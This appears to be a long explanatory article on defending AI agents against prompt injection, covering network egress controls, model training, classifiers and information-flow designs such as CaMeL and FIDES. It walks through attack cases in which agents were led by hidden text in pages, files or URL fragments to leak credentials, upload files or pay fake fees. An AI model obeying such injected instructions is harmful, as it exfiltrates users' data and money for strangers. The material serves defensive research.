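HashJack illustrates the main lesson of Klein's 2005 paper, that a filter cannot inspect data that bypasses it. In both attacks, the server sends a harmless page, and software on the user's side passes the URL fragment to something that can act on it. Changing that software works better than adding a server filter. Claude for Chrome resisted HashJack because it did not pass the fragment on, so it did not need to detect whether the text was malicious.

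Site developers can fix DOM-based XSS because it requires a mistake in their JavaScript, but HashJack can use the address of a site that has no such mistake. Simonovich notes that a Content Security Policy does not stop HashJack because the attack does not alter the page. The bank in his example can do almost nothing, while one update to the assistant protects its users on every site. This is an advantage over DOM-based XSS, which thousands of site owners had to fix on their own pages.

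The comparison is weakest where text becomes an instruction. JavaScript and HTML have a grammar, so a program can tell whether a piece of text is data or code. Encoding and the taint-tracking filter of Stock and colleagues both depended on that distinction.

Natural language offers no test for separating instructions from data. Language models process both as a single sequence of tokens, according to Chrome for Developers. Browsers encode some characters in a URL fragment, but this doesn't stop an instruction in English, which consists mostly of ordinary letters that the encoding leaves unchanged.

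A web tutorial can display a dangerous script without the browser running it by encoding the script's brackets. A tutorial on prompt injection has no equivalent way to show an example that a model can read but cannot follow. Khodayari and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched for nearly 4,000 typical injection phrases. Only about half of the 31,206 matches were real injections, and many of the others came from articles or documentation about such attacks, so the researchers had to judge the context to tell them apart.

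Code that reaches a sink also behaves more predictably than text given to a model, because a given browser runs the same script the same way each time. In the WebMCP experiment, one malicious description, hidden in 1,203 words about legal compliance, succeeded in 72% of runs with Gemini and in none of 40 runs with Claude. A test on one model is therefore a poor guide to how another will behave. The false "read-only" label worked on all three models, and it contained no instruction for a sanitizer to remove.

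## What can network and server defenses still do for an agent?

Attackers can word or hide an injection in many ways, but to steal data they must get the agent to send it somewhere. A firewall can block any connection to an address the agent has no reason to contact, without having to recognize malicious text.

### Limiting where an agent can connect

The strictest common way to control an agent's outgoing traffic, or egress, is an allowlist, which lets the agent connect only to listed servers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run commands in a sandbox that denies network access by default. A proxy outside the sandbox enforces the allowlist and prompts the user about new addresses.

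Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes a case in which only such limits would have helped. In an internal test, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the prompt came from the user, a classifier for suspicious third-party text had nothing to flag. Either blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't read them would have prevented the leak.

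Egress rules also protect an organization's internal systems. An agent on a company's server can often reach addresses that outsiders can't, and an injection may exploit this. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends denying all connections except those the agent needs, which works even after an attacker has taken control of the model. The paper gives network defenses a smaller role against attacks that stay inside the application or run in a visitor's browser, such as cross-site scripting through the model's output.

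### The Silent Egress experiment

Many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any link in a conversation. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructions in such a preview could make an agent leak a secret. Their agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model running on their own computer, with made-up sensitive data in its context. The user always asked the agent to summarize a page, and the page told the agent to send the secret to the attacker's server.

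The researchers put the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. The link led to the page directly or through redirects, and the agent had to send the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and a request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). No request reached it in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked normal, so a check on the answer would have missed the leak.

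Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. A request got through in 238 of 240 runs when the agent sent the secret whole and in 185 of 240 when it sent pieces. The first request contained recognizable sensitive data in 97% of the whole-secret group and 26% of the split-secret group. The paper reports an even lower figure for the first three requests together, which is impossible under its own definition, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain.

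The researchers then tested defenses against one of the most successful versions, with 30 runs for each.

| Defense | Agent tried to send data | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions in web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 57% | 57% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
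| Blocklist of suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" in the address | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text in the address | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist result is the clearest because the agent tried to reach the attacker's domain every time and never succeeded. It was also nearly certain in advance because the researchers had chosen a domain that was plainly not on the list. The blocklist result is weaker evidence because the list included the word "collect", which was part of the attacker's address in the test. The last filter had nothing to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text while the filter was on, but a filter that acts after the model makes a request should not change what the model requests.

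The setup favored the attacker, with the secret in plain view, minimal instructions and a single small model, so the 88% is a poor estimate of the risk in commercial products.

Lan and colleagues conclude that network controls are more reliable than warnings to the model but not sufficient, because an attacker can still receive data through a hacked legitimate site or a redirect on a trusted one. They therefore also recommend tracking provenance, which means recording which inputs influenced each request. A request containing four characters of a password looks harmless, but a record showing that a stranger's web page prompted it would reveal the attack. They tested the network controls but did not build the provenance tracking, so that recommendation is untested.

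### Data can leave through an approved address

Anthropic had this problem in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own servers because the agent can't work without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to those servers using the attacker's access key. The proxy let the files through to the attacker's Anthropic account because the destination was on the allowlist.

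Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as permission to use every function available at that address. Its fix was to add a second proxy inside the virtual machine that reads requests to Anthropic's servers and passes only those carrying that session's own credentials. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* also argues that rules about whole domains are often too coarse, though Formal has an interest in selling finer controls.

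A provider can also control outbound traffic for its users. OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in February 2026 and, according to Willison (2026), was making it available to personal accounts by June. In this mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* says the setting also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads. The mode therefore removes many of the features that make an agent useful, and OpenAI recommends it only for people who handle sensitive data.

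Lockdown Mode does not remove prompt injections. Instructions in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and data may still leak through connected apps. The mode also does not affect Codex's network access.

### Reading encrypted traffic

An organization can install its own certificate on employees' devices to read encrypted traffic, not just the name of the server it goes to. A proxy then decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. *Gateway HTTP filtering and TLS decryption*, a practitioner's blog post, warns that some apps reject such certificates and stop working unless the organization exempts those apps. The proxy also can't read encrypted traffic from a personal phone that doesn't have the certificate.

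An AI gateway receives model calls from an organization's agents and forwards them to the model provider, so it can read the calls without intercepting anyone else's connection. It sees the whole context and the model's reply, including any proposed tool call, and can block that tool call before the runtime executes it. A proxy in this position can also add the provider's access key to each model call, as Formal describes for Claude Code, so the agent never holds a provider key that an injection could steal.

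| Control | What it can read | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist without decryption | The name of the server | What the agent sends to an approved server |
| Decrypting proxy | Full requests and responses, including model calls | Apps that reject the certificate; devices without it |
| AI gateway | The context and the model's reply | Traffic from the tools themselves; agents that nobody has connected to it |

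Decryption exposes more private data for agents than for ordinary browsing, because a single model call may contain the user's emails, documents and earlier conversation, and the proxy can read all of it. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2026), accepts web-filtering proxies for purposes such as protecting computer systems and blocking malicious sites. It forbids reusing the data for incompatible purposes and warns against excessive surveillance of employees. According to Mondaq, CNIL sets log retention at six months to a year and expects organizations that use a cloud service to pseudonymize the data they send to it.

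Sensitive data is also readable at the proxy. SecurityWeek reported that in 2019 the US National Security Agency advised organizations to decrypt traffic only once within their network, partly because repeated inspection makes it harder to judge whether a server is trustworthy.

### Injections in ordinary web pages

Filters on incoming traffic are still useful when the injection is part of a normal page. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two such campaigns in July 2026. In the first, attackers used search-engine tricks to promote fake software documentation. They used text hidden from human readers to tell AI agents that fixing an error required a $3 license. In the second, attackers imitated a cryptocurrency service and told models to treat the fake site as the official one.

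Zscaler, which sells network security, tested 26 models on both sites. On the first site, the agent had simulated payment tools and no spending limit, and it paid when running on two versions of Llama and two of Gemini. On the second, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each judged the fake site legitimate in one of the tests. No model made this mistake when it also had the genuine site for comparison. Zscaler did not report that any real agent had paid. The attackers' cryptocurrency account had received money, but in larger amounts than this scam requested.

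A decrypting proxy could have found the hidden text, and a simpler filter could have blocked the sites by name once someone had reported them. Egress control would have been less certain to help, because one way to pay was through Stripe, which a shopping agent's allowlist might well include.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for prompt injections and found little sophistication, but malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most matches for simple search patterns were harmless, and Khodayari and colleagues had also found many harmless matches. A proxy that blocked every match would therefore mainly block pages that discuss prompt injection.

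Unusual HTTP headers are easier to filter. Headers are lines of technical information that a server sends ahead of the page, and a proxy could delete the unusual ones before an agent reads them, without human visitors noticing. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined 217 million responses and found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI agents. Only 30 of those sites had headers containing attempted injections.

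### What a site's server can do

A site's server can clean up text that other people write. In the web crawl by Khodayari and colleagues, 2,124 injections (17.6%) were in such text, including job advertisements and marketplace listings, all on 25 sites. Each of those sites could protect many agents by removing text that human visitors can't see. The sites would have more trouble filtering a visible sentence that looks normal to a person but that a model reads as a command.

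The server can also use a Content Security Policy to restrict which scripts may load, which limits who can offer WebMCP tools to an agent. This doesn't help if an approved advertising script turns malicious. For its own tools, the site can write plain descriptions, keep visitors' comments out of them and apply the "read-only" label only where it is true.

An agent can't verify any of this, and Anthropic points out that a tool on someone else's server can change after the user has approved it. The site should therefore also check permissions whenever a tool sends it a request. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* similarly recommends requiring a login for administrative functions, even for requests from inside the network. The agent may still be following a stranger's instructions, but it can then do only what the user's account allows.

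None of these measures can clean a URL fragment.

### What the model provider can read

The provider of a cloud model receives the whole context, including any URL fragment in it. Because it serves many customers, it could also notice the same suspicious sentence in thousands of unrelated conversations. No server was in this position with DOM-based XSS, because the attacker's text and the page's code came together only in the visitor's browser.

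The provider lacks reliable information about where each part of the context came from. Suppose a browser assistant puts the page's address and the user's question into one message. The provider can read an instruction in the address, but it can't tell whether the user typed the address, copied it or clicked on a stranger's link. The runtime has more information, because it took the address from the browser and the question from the text box. Unless it labels them, the provider doesn't receive that information.

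Anthropic put its Cowork fix on the user's computer because an upload from a hijacked Cowork session looked the same to its servers as one from any other customer. Only the virtual machine could identify which credentials belonged to the session.

Labels help only if something enforces them. In the Silent Egress test, tags around untrusted text made no difference because the model could ignore them. A provider's software could instead use labels to apply a fixed rule, such as one that stops text from a web page from triggering a payment. The software would still depend on the runtime to label the text correctly.

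Converting a page to plain text can also remove the information about which text is hidden. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages that contained real injections. The models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received plain text and 1.1% when they received HTML. Part of the difference arose because the HTML was too long for some models, which then failed to answer. A provider or gateway that simplifies pages should still remove hidden text first, while it can identify it.

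### When the model runs on the device

A model that runs on the user's device, such as the one Chrome installs, is better for privacy, but the provider can't see the context and a gateway has no model calls to inspect. The agent in the Silent Egress study used a local model. A proxy could have acted when the malicious page arrived over the network or when the stolen data left, but no outside server received the context in between.

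Models that fit on a personal device are also usually small, and small models were the most vulnerable in Khodayari and colleagues' test. They followed 8% of the injections in plain text, while the other groups of models followed 2.4% to 3.4%. Across all formats, small models pointed out the injection in 4.8% of runs, compared with 25.1% for commercial models such as GPT. The test covered only summaries, and newer small models may do better.

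An allowlist works equally well wherever the model runs if the attack needs a connection. It can't stop a local model from following instructions in a file and deleting the user's documents.

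## Can the model, or a classifier in front of it, do the filtering?

An injected instruction may come from a URL fragment, a phone notification, a README file or a note in the agent's memory, but the model has to read it before following it. A model that reliably ignored such instructions would protect its users on all of these routes, even on an offline laptop, because its training is part of the model. The main exceptions are attacks like BragJack on Chrome, which apparently bypassed the model.

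OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which agents had a browsing task but no internet access, so no website could send them instructions. Instead, OpenAI stored a fake message board in the browser's local cache, with messages urging the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed them in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, followed them in none. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke failures, so the 52% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Both models faced the same board, so the improvement came from the model and not from a filter.

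### Ranking instructions by who gave them

A model follows the ranking of roles in its context, such as system above user, only if it has been trained to. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described how to train this "instruction hierarchy". The trainers write conversations in which a lower-ranking message conflicts with a higher-ranking one, and they reward the response that follows the higher one. Text that a tool returns ranks lowest, so the model should use it as information and not obey instructions in it. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a hidden request to forward the calendar, the rewarded response summarizes the email without forwarding the calendar.

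A model can resist some attacks better than others. OpenAI distinguishes direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, from indirect ones, in which the instructions are planted in content the agent reads. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because an agent often needs instructions it finds in files. When a user asks it to install a program, for example, it should follow the steps in the README. An injected step in that README has the same rank as the genuine ones, so the model has to work out which steps serve the user's request.

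The ranking also works only if the runtime labels text correctly. If the address in a HashJack attack is included in the user's message, even a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will give the attacker's words the same authority as the user's.

### Marking untrusted text

In 2024, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed another early method, spotlighting, which changes untrusted text so that the model can recognize it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes it as encoding the text with delimiters or simple transformations. The simplest version puts a delimiter before and after the text. A stronger version inserts a special character between the words, so that a sentence in the middle of a long page is also marked. The prompt includes an instruction not to obey any marked text.

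These marks resemble the ones in a taint-tracking browser, but no program checks them before the agent acts. The model may read the mark and follow the instruction anyway, as it did in the Silent Egress experiment. Google uses a related technique in Gemini, where it surrounds the content with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore hostile instructions.

StruQ and SecAlign, two research methods from 2024, train the model to respect the boundary between instructions and data. StruQ, short for "structured queries", has three parts:

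1. The program puts the user's instruction and the untrusted data in separate sections, with reserved delimiters between them.
2. It deletes any copies of those delimiters from the data, so an attacker cannot fake the start of a new instruction section.
3. The developers train the model on examples in which the data also contains an instruction. The correct response answers only the instruction section.

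Deleting the delimiters is ordinary sanitization, as dependable as encoding brackets on a web page, because the program looks for known strings. But it protects only the boundary of the data section. Whether the model ignores an instruction inside that section still depends on its training.

SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses, a right answer that follows the user and a wrong one that follows the injection. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong one less likely. It compares both probabilities with those of the original model, which discourages unnecessary changes to the model's other behavior.

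These early methods learned from attacks that researchers had prepared in advance. Since then, vendors have automated the search for attacks. Google said in June 2025 that training on adversarial data had significantly improved Gemini 2.5's resistance. OpenAI built a model, GPT-Red, rewarded it for finding attacks, and trains its other models to resist them. Those models must also complete legitimate tasks, because otherwise they could score perfectly by refusing to use anything they read.

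### Classifiers that scan the context

A classifier is a separate program that estimates whether a text contains an injection. The runtime or the model provider can run it before the main model reads the text and, if it detects an injection, remove the text, stop the task or warn the user. This lets a company add protection without retraining the main model.

The simplest detectors search for phrases typical of attacks. Munirathinam, who develops the open-source detector prompt-shield, tested its pattern rules on 8,276 attacks from three collections that were not used to design it. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions and about 99% of attempts to steal data. They caught only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections, which lacked the usual keywords.

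A trained classifier can recognize an attack even when it is reworded. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, one such classifier, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, small enough to check many pages with little compute. Other systems use a second large language model to inspect the input. According to Munirathinam, trained classifiers handle rewording better than fixed rules but often flag legitimate questions about prompt injection.

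A detector that scores well on one test may also do poorly on another. One of prompt-shield's detectors looks for abrupt changes in writing style. It scored perfectly on an artificial test set that Munirathinam had released with it, but found none of the injections in a new set of 50 business documents, 30 of which contained one. Together, this detector, the pattern rules and another detector found 73%. Published defenses have also done much worse against attackers who adapt to them than on fixed tests. Munirathinam cites a 2025 study in which such attackers defeated each of eight defenses more than half the time.

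### What the vendors have measured

The latest models are much harder to manipulate than models from early 2026. OpenAI publishes its own results, and several of Anthropic's are reported in The Decoder, Vachhani (2026), *When Guardrails Fail*, and the summary *Prompt Injection Robustness*. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in two kinds of test. In the computer-use tests, the agent operates a computer through its screen. The other tests use attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan and cover several kinds of agent work.

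| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | 17.8% | Vachhani |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with extra safeguards) | Vachhani |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 1 | 0.43% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
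| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |

OpenAI's results come from 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from rounds of its public arena up to April 2026. Nobody could have adapted those attacks to Astra, which OpenAI released five months later. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on, so its results are not strictly comparable with Anthropic's.

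In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated attacker from GPT-Red, the same program OpenAI uses for training, generated the attacks, so Astra may do less well against attackers with a different approach.

The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser-use test scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, up to 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level. Test designers do not choose scenarios at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

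Anthropic has also tested coding agents against an attacker that adapts. Given 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8 (Digital Applied, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test, but also reports that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

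Comparable figures for Google's Gemini 4 are harder to find. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around office tasks, claims to be the only known benchmark in which attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon have succeeded. That may mean the model is very robust or that few outsiders have tested it. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding attacks that others miss.

Demonstrations on finished products have been less reassuring than the vendors' tests. In June 2026, the security company LayerX got six AI browsers and browser plugins to send a user's login credentials to an attacker by presenting the situation as a game. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the problem in its Atlas browser, while LayerX said that Anthropic's attempted fix had failed. The credentials were harmless test data, and some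 of the models behind these products have since changed. The demonstration does not give a success rate, but it shows that an attack outside the vendors' tests could work on several companies' products.

### Why a small success rate still matters

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. OpenAI's internal results imply a *p* of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra.

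| Attempts | Chance of success at 3.77% each | Chance of success at 0.21% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 44% | 3% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 88% |

An attacker has an even chance of succeeding after about 18 attempts at the older rate and about 330 at the newer one. The improvement makes attacks slower and easier to notice, but it does not stop someone who can easily keep trying.

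Real attempts are not independent. Attacks on Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 17.8% per attempt. By the formula, success within 200 attempts would be virtually certain, but the measured rate was 78.6%. An average can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose an attack always works on two of ten tasks and never works on the other eight. The average success rate is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 200.

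The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

Defenders can learn from failed attempts too. Prompt-shield keeps a record of suspicious input from each source. In one test, it blocked an input because of ten earlier ones from the same source, each too weak to trigger an alarm. The record is less useful if the attacker spreads the attempts over many unrelated websites.

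An attacker may also not care whose agent falls for the attack. If 10,000 agents read an injection that works 0.21% of the time, an average of 21 will follow it, whether or not their outcomes are independent. As TechRepublic points out, these rates describe the attacks in a test, not the probability of a breach in ordinary use. Most web pages contain no injection, but a determined attacker may have a more effective one than any in the test.

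### Whether the vendors expect to solve it

OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, called it "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." Anthropic has made the most optimistic statement, that Opus 5 is nearly immune in the company's own software, but the repeated attempts described above could still succeed.

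OpenAI now compares prompt injection to social engineering, in which a criminal deceives an employee, according to Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*. A bank trains its staff to recognize fraud, but it also limits how much money one employee can transfer. An agent's design can likewise limit the harm if someone fools the model. Google already combines Gemini's training and classifiers with other measures, such as removing suspicious links and asking the user to confirm some actions.

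### What a model can do that an XSS filter could not

Detectors that search for typical injection phrases have much the same weakness as early XSS filters that searched for typical scripts. A model can do better because it uses the text's meaning. It can recognize an instruction that an attacker has reworded or translated, and detect that a mention of the user's calendar is out of place in a recipe.

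When a model detects an attack, it also has better options than Chrome's XSS Auditor, which had to remove the script or block the page. The model can ignore the injected sentence, finish the user's task and mention what it found. Progress has also been much faster. The success rate of a single attack on computer use fell about 40-fold between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released two months apart.

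But models and classifiers judge text without reliable information about where it came from, and sometimes the origin is the only difference between a legitimate request and an attack. "Send the March invoices to the new accountant" is a normal instruction from the user's manager but may be an attempted theft in an email from a stranger. Because the words are the same, a model can't distinguish the two by understanding language better.

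## Does taint tracking carry over to an AI agent's context?

Taint tracking records where text came from, which a model can't tell from the words alone when a manager and a stranger write the same sentence. In a browser, the record is precise because programs mostly copy text, and each character keeps a label showing its source. A language model writes new text, and every word can depend on everything in the context. For example, an agent that has read the user's request, a web page and an email may quote the page exactly but choose that quotation because of an instruction in the email.

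### The cautious answer

Information-flow control labels data by trust and secrecy and enforces rules on where data with each label may go. When nobody can follow how a program works, the standard rule is to give its output the most restrictive label of any input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to language models.

In the simplest version, each message in the context is labeled trusted or untrusted. The model's reply, including any tool call in it, is labeled trusted if every message is trusted and untrusted otherwise. Secrecy labels can be lists of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read text that draws on both.

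The runtime checks these labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call is trusted. It may send information only to people who are allowed to read everything used to produce it.

These rules are safe because they are conservative, but they soon block useful work. Once the agent opens an email from a stranger, its context stays untrusted, and the agent can no longer send a message that the user asked for at the start. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a travel agency, a bank and the messaging service Slack. An agent running on GPT-4o completed 93% of the Slack tasks without the rules and 20% with them.

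One remedy is to estimate which inputs influenced a reply and drop the other inputs' labels. *Sightline* (2026) calls the unnecessary labels "label creep" and compares ways of removing them on AgentDojo. One existing method, AttnTrace, removed 38.3% of the creep, and six others removed at most 15.7%. *Sightline*'s own method removed the most, though its lead over AttnTrace was not statistically significant. It kept the labels on almost all attack flows, and no attack got past a rule that required trusted data. But these methods only estimate influence, so they could remove a label that mattered.

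CaMeL and FIDES avoid such estimates. They keep the cautious rule and prevent untrusted text from reaching the model that decides what to do.

### CaMeL writes the plan before reading anything

Both designs draw on an idea from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). The agent uses a privileged model, which chooses the actions but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but cannot use tools.

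CaMeL comes from the paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, published by Google DeepMind in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools.
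2. It writes a Python program that contains every tool call the task may need.
3. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' results in variables. The privileged model doesn't read them.
4. When a step requires reading text, for instance to summarize it, the program hands the variable to the quarantined model and stores the answer in another variable.
5. The interpreter records which data each variable depends on. Before each tool call, it checks a policy, such as whether the recipient of an email may read the data in it.

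An injected instruction can change what the program's variables contain. If a branch depends on a web page, the page can also determine which branch runs. The page cannot add a step, so it cannot cause a payment unless the program already contains one.

The privileged model has to plan without seeing any tool results, so it must know the format of each tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions in their tests. Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", are hard to plan until the agent has read the list.

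### FIDES hides untrusted text behind variables

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns a result, the runtime compares each part's label with the context's label. If a part would make the context less trusted, the runtime stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, the model might see an email's date and a placeholder for its body.

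The planning model can pass a variable labeled untrusted to a tool without reading it, or ask an isolated model a question about it. The isolated model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable with the same label. The planning model can also read the variable directly, but its context then takes on the untrusted label.

Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from untrusted text. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails contains a meeting request. FIDES can limit the isolated model to a yes or no answer and record this limit in the label. The planning model then reads one bit of untrusted information, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may allow it to continue. An attacker could still cause a false yes, which would create an unwanted calendar entry. Costa and colleagues did not use these restricted answers in their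 AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks did not need them.

### An example: emailing a summary

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to Ana, whose address is in the request. The page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's contacts to a stranger. This scenario adapts an example from Costa and colleagues in which the agent summarizes emails and posts the result on Slack.

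| Step | Cautious labels alone | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Context: trusted | Context: trusted |
| The agent fetches the page | The text enters the context. Context: untrusted | The text goes into `#page`. Variable: untrusted. Context: trusted |
| The agent obtains a summary | The model writes it. Summary: untrusted | The isolated model writes `#summary`. Variable: untrusted. Context: trusted |
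| The agent proposes the email to Ana | Call, address and body: untrusted. Refused | Call and address: trusted. Body: untrusted. Allowed |

With cautious labels alone, the runtime blocks both the attacker's email and the one the user wanted. With FIDES, the planning model never reads the hidden instruction. The example policy requires a trusted call and a trusted address but allows untrusted text in the body.

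The runtime would refuse the email if the user had asked the agent to send it to an address given on the page, because the address would then be untrusted. It would also refuse if the planning model had opened `#page` before proposing the email. The secrecy rule would stop the email if the summary drew on a salary file that Ana may not read.

CaMeL would handle the request with a three-line program that fetches the page, has the quarantined model summarize it, and sends the result to Ana.

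Neither system guarantees that the summary is accurate. Text on the page can still cause the isolated model to write something false, and Ana will receive it from someone she trusts. A policy could also require the email body to be trusted, but then the agent could never email a summary of a stranger's page.

### Security, completed tasks and cost

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an unprotected agent and with cautious labels alone, running all three on GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack and the number of injections that succeeded in a separate test.

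| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Cautious labels alone | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The researchers corrected the last column by hand because AgentDojo had counted some harmless outcomes as successful attacks, including calls that the runtime had blocked. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent and 42% for cautious labels alone. With o1, a model better at reasoning, FIDES's lead over cautious labels grew from 8 to 16 points. FIDES did worse only on travel, where many tools were safe to use in an untrusted context and the variables mainly confused the model.

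Hiding the text was not enough by itself. When the researchers switched off the policy checks, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, because the planning model sometimes opened a variable and then followed the instructions in it.

Two groups with competing systems have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code to run the whole benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran the banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2, with and without CaMeL's policies.

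| Rerun of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all four settings | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |

The last two rows include only the attacked runs that finished. Most of the protection against attackers came from fixing the plan in advance. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attack needed an action that a program written for that task would never include. In the other 47, an attack could in principle have worked, but none did, even with the policies off. With another model, MiMo-v2.5, attacks succeeded in three of 141 such runs without the policies and in none with them. The policies almost halved the number of completed tasks with both models.

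CaMeL shows less benefit on AgentDojo with current models. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who share an author with the CaMeL paper, built a multi-agent version of the benchmark. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded in 1.5% of runs with Claude Fable 5 and in none with GPT-5.5. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, so GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to new ones. CaMeL's main advantage is that it limits what an injection can do even if the model fails to recognize it. Better models also lose fewer completed tasks under CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL without policies reduced the completion rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

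Both designs use more computation than an unprotected agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task. In FIDES, each question to the isolated model adds another step, and Costa and colleagues had not tried to optimize this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen, reported a "token count explosion" with FIDES.

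### Detecting a flow after the run

NeuroTaint, a system by Cai and colleagues, uses an agent's logs to reconstruct flows. It looks for text that reached a sink, text that influenced a decision, and text that an agent stored in one session and used in another.

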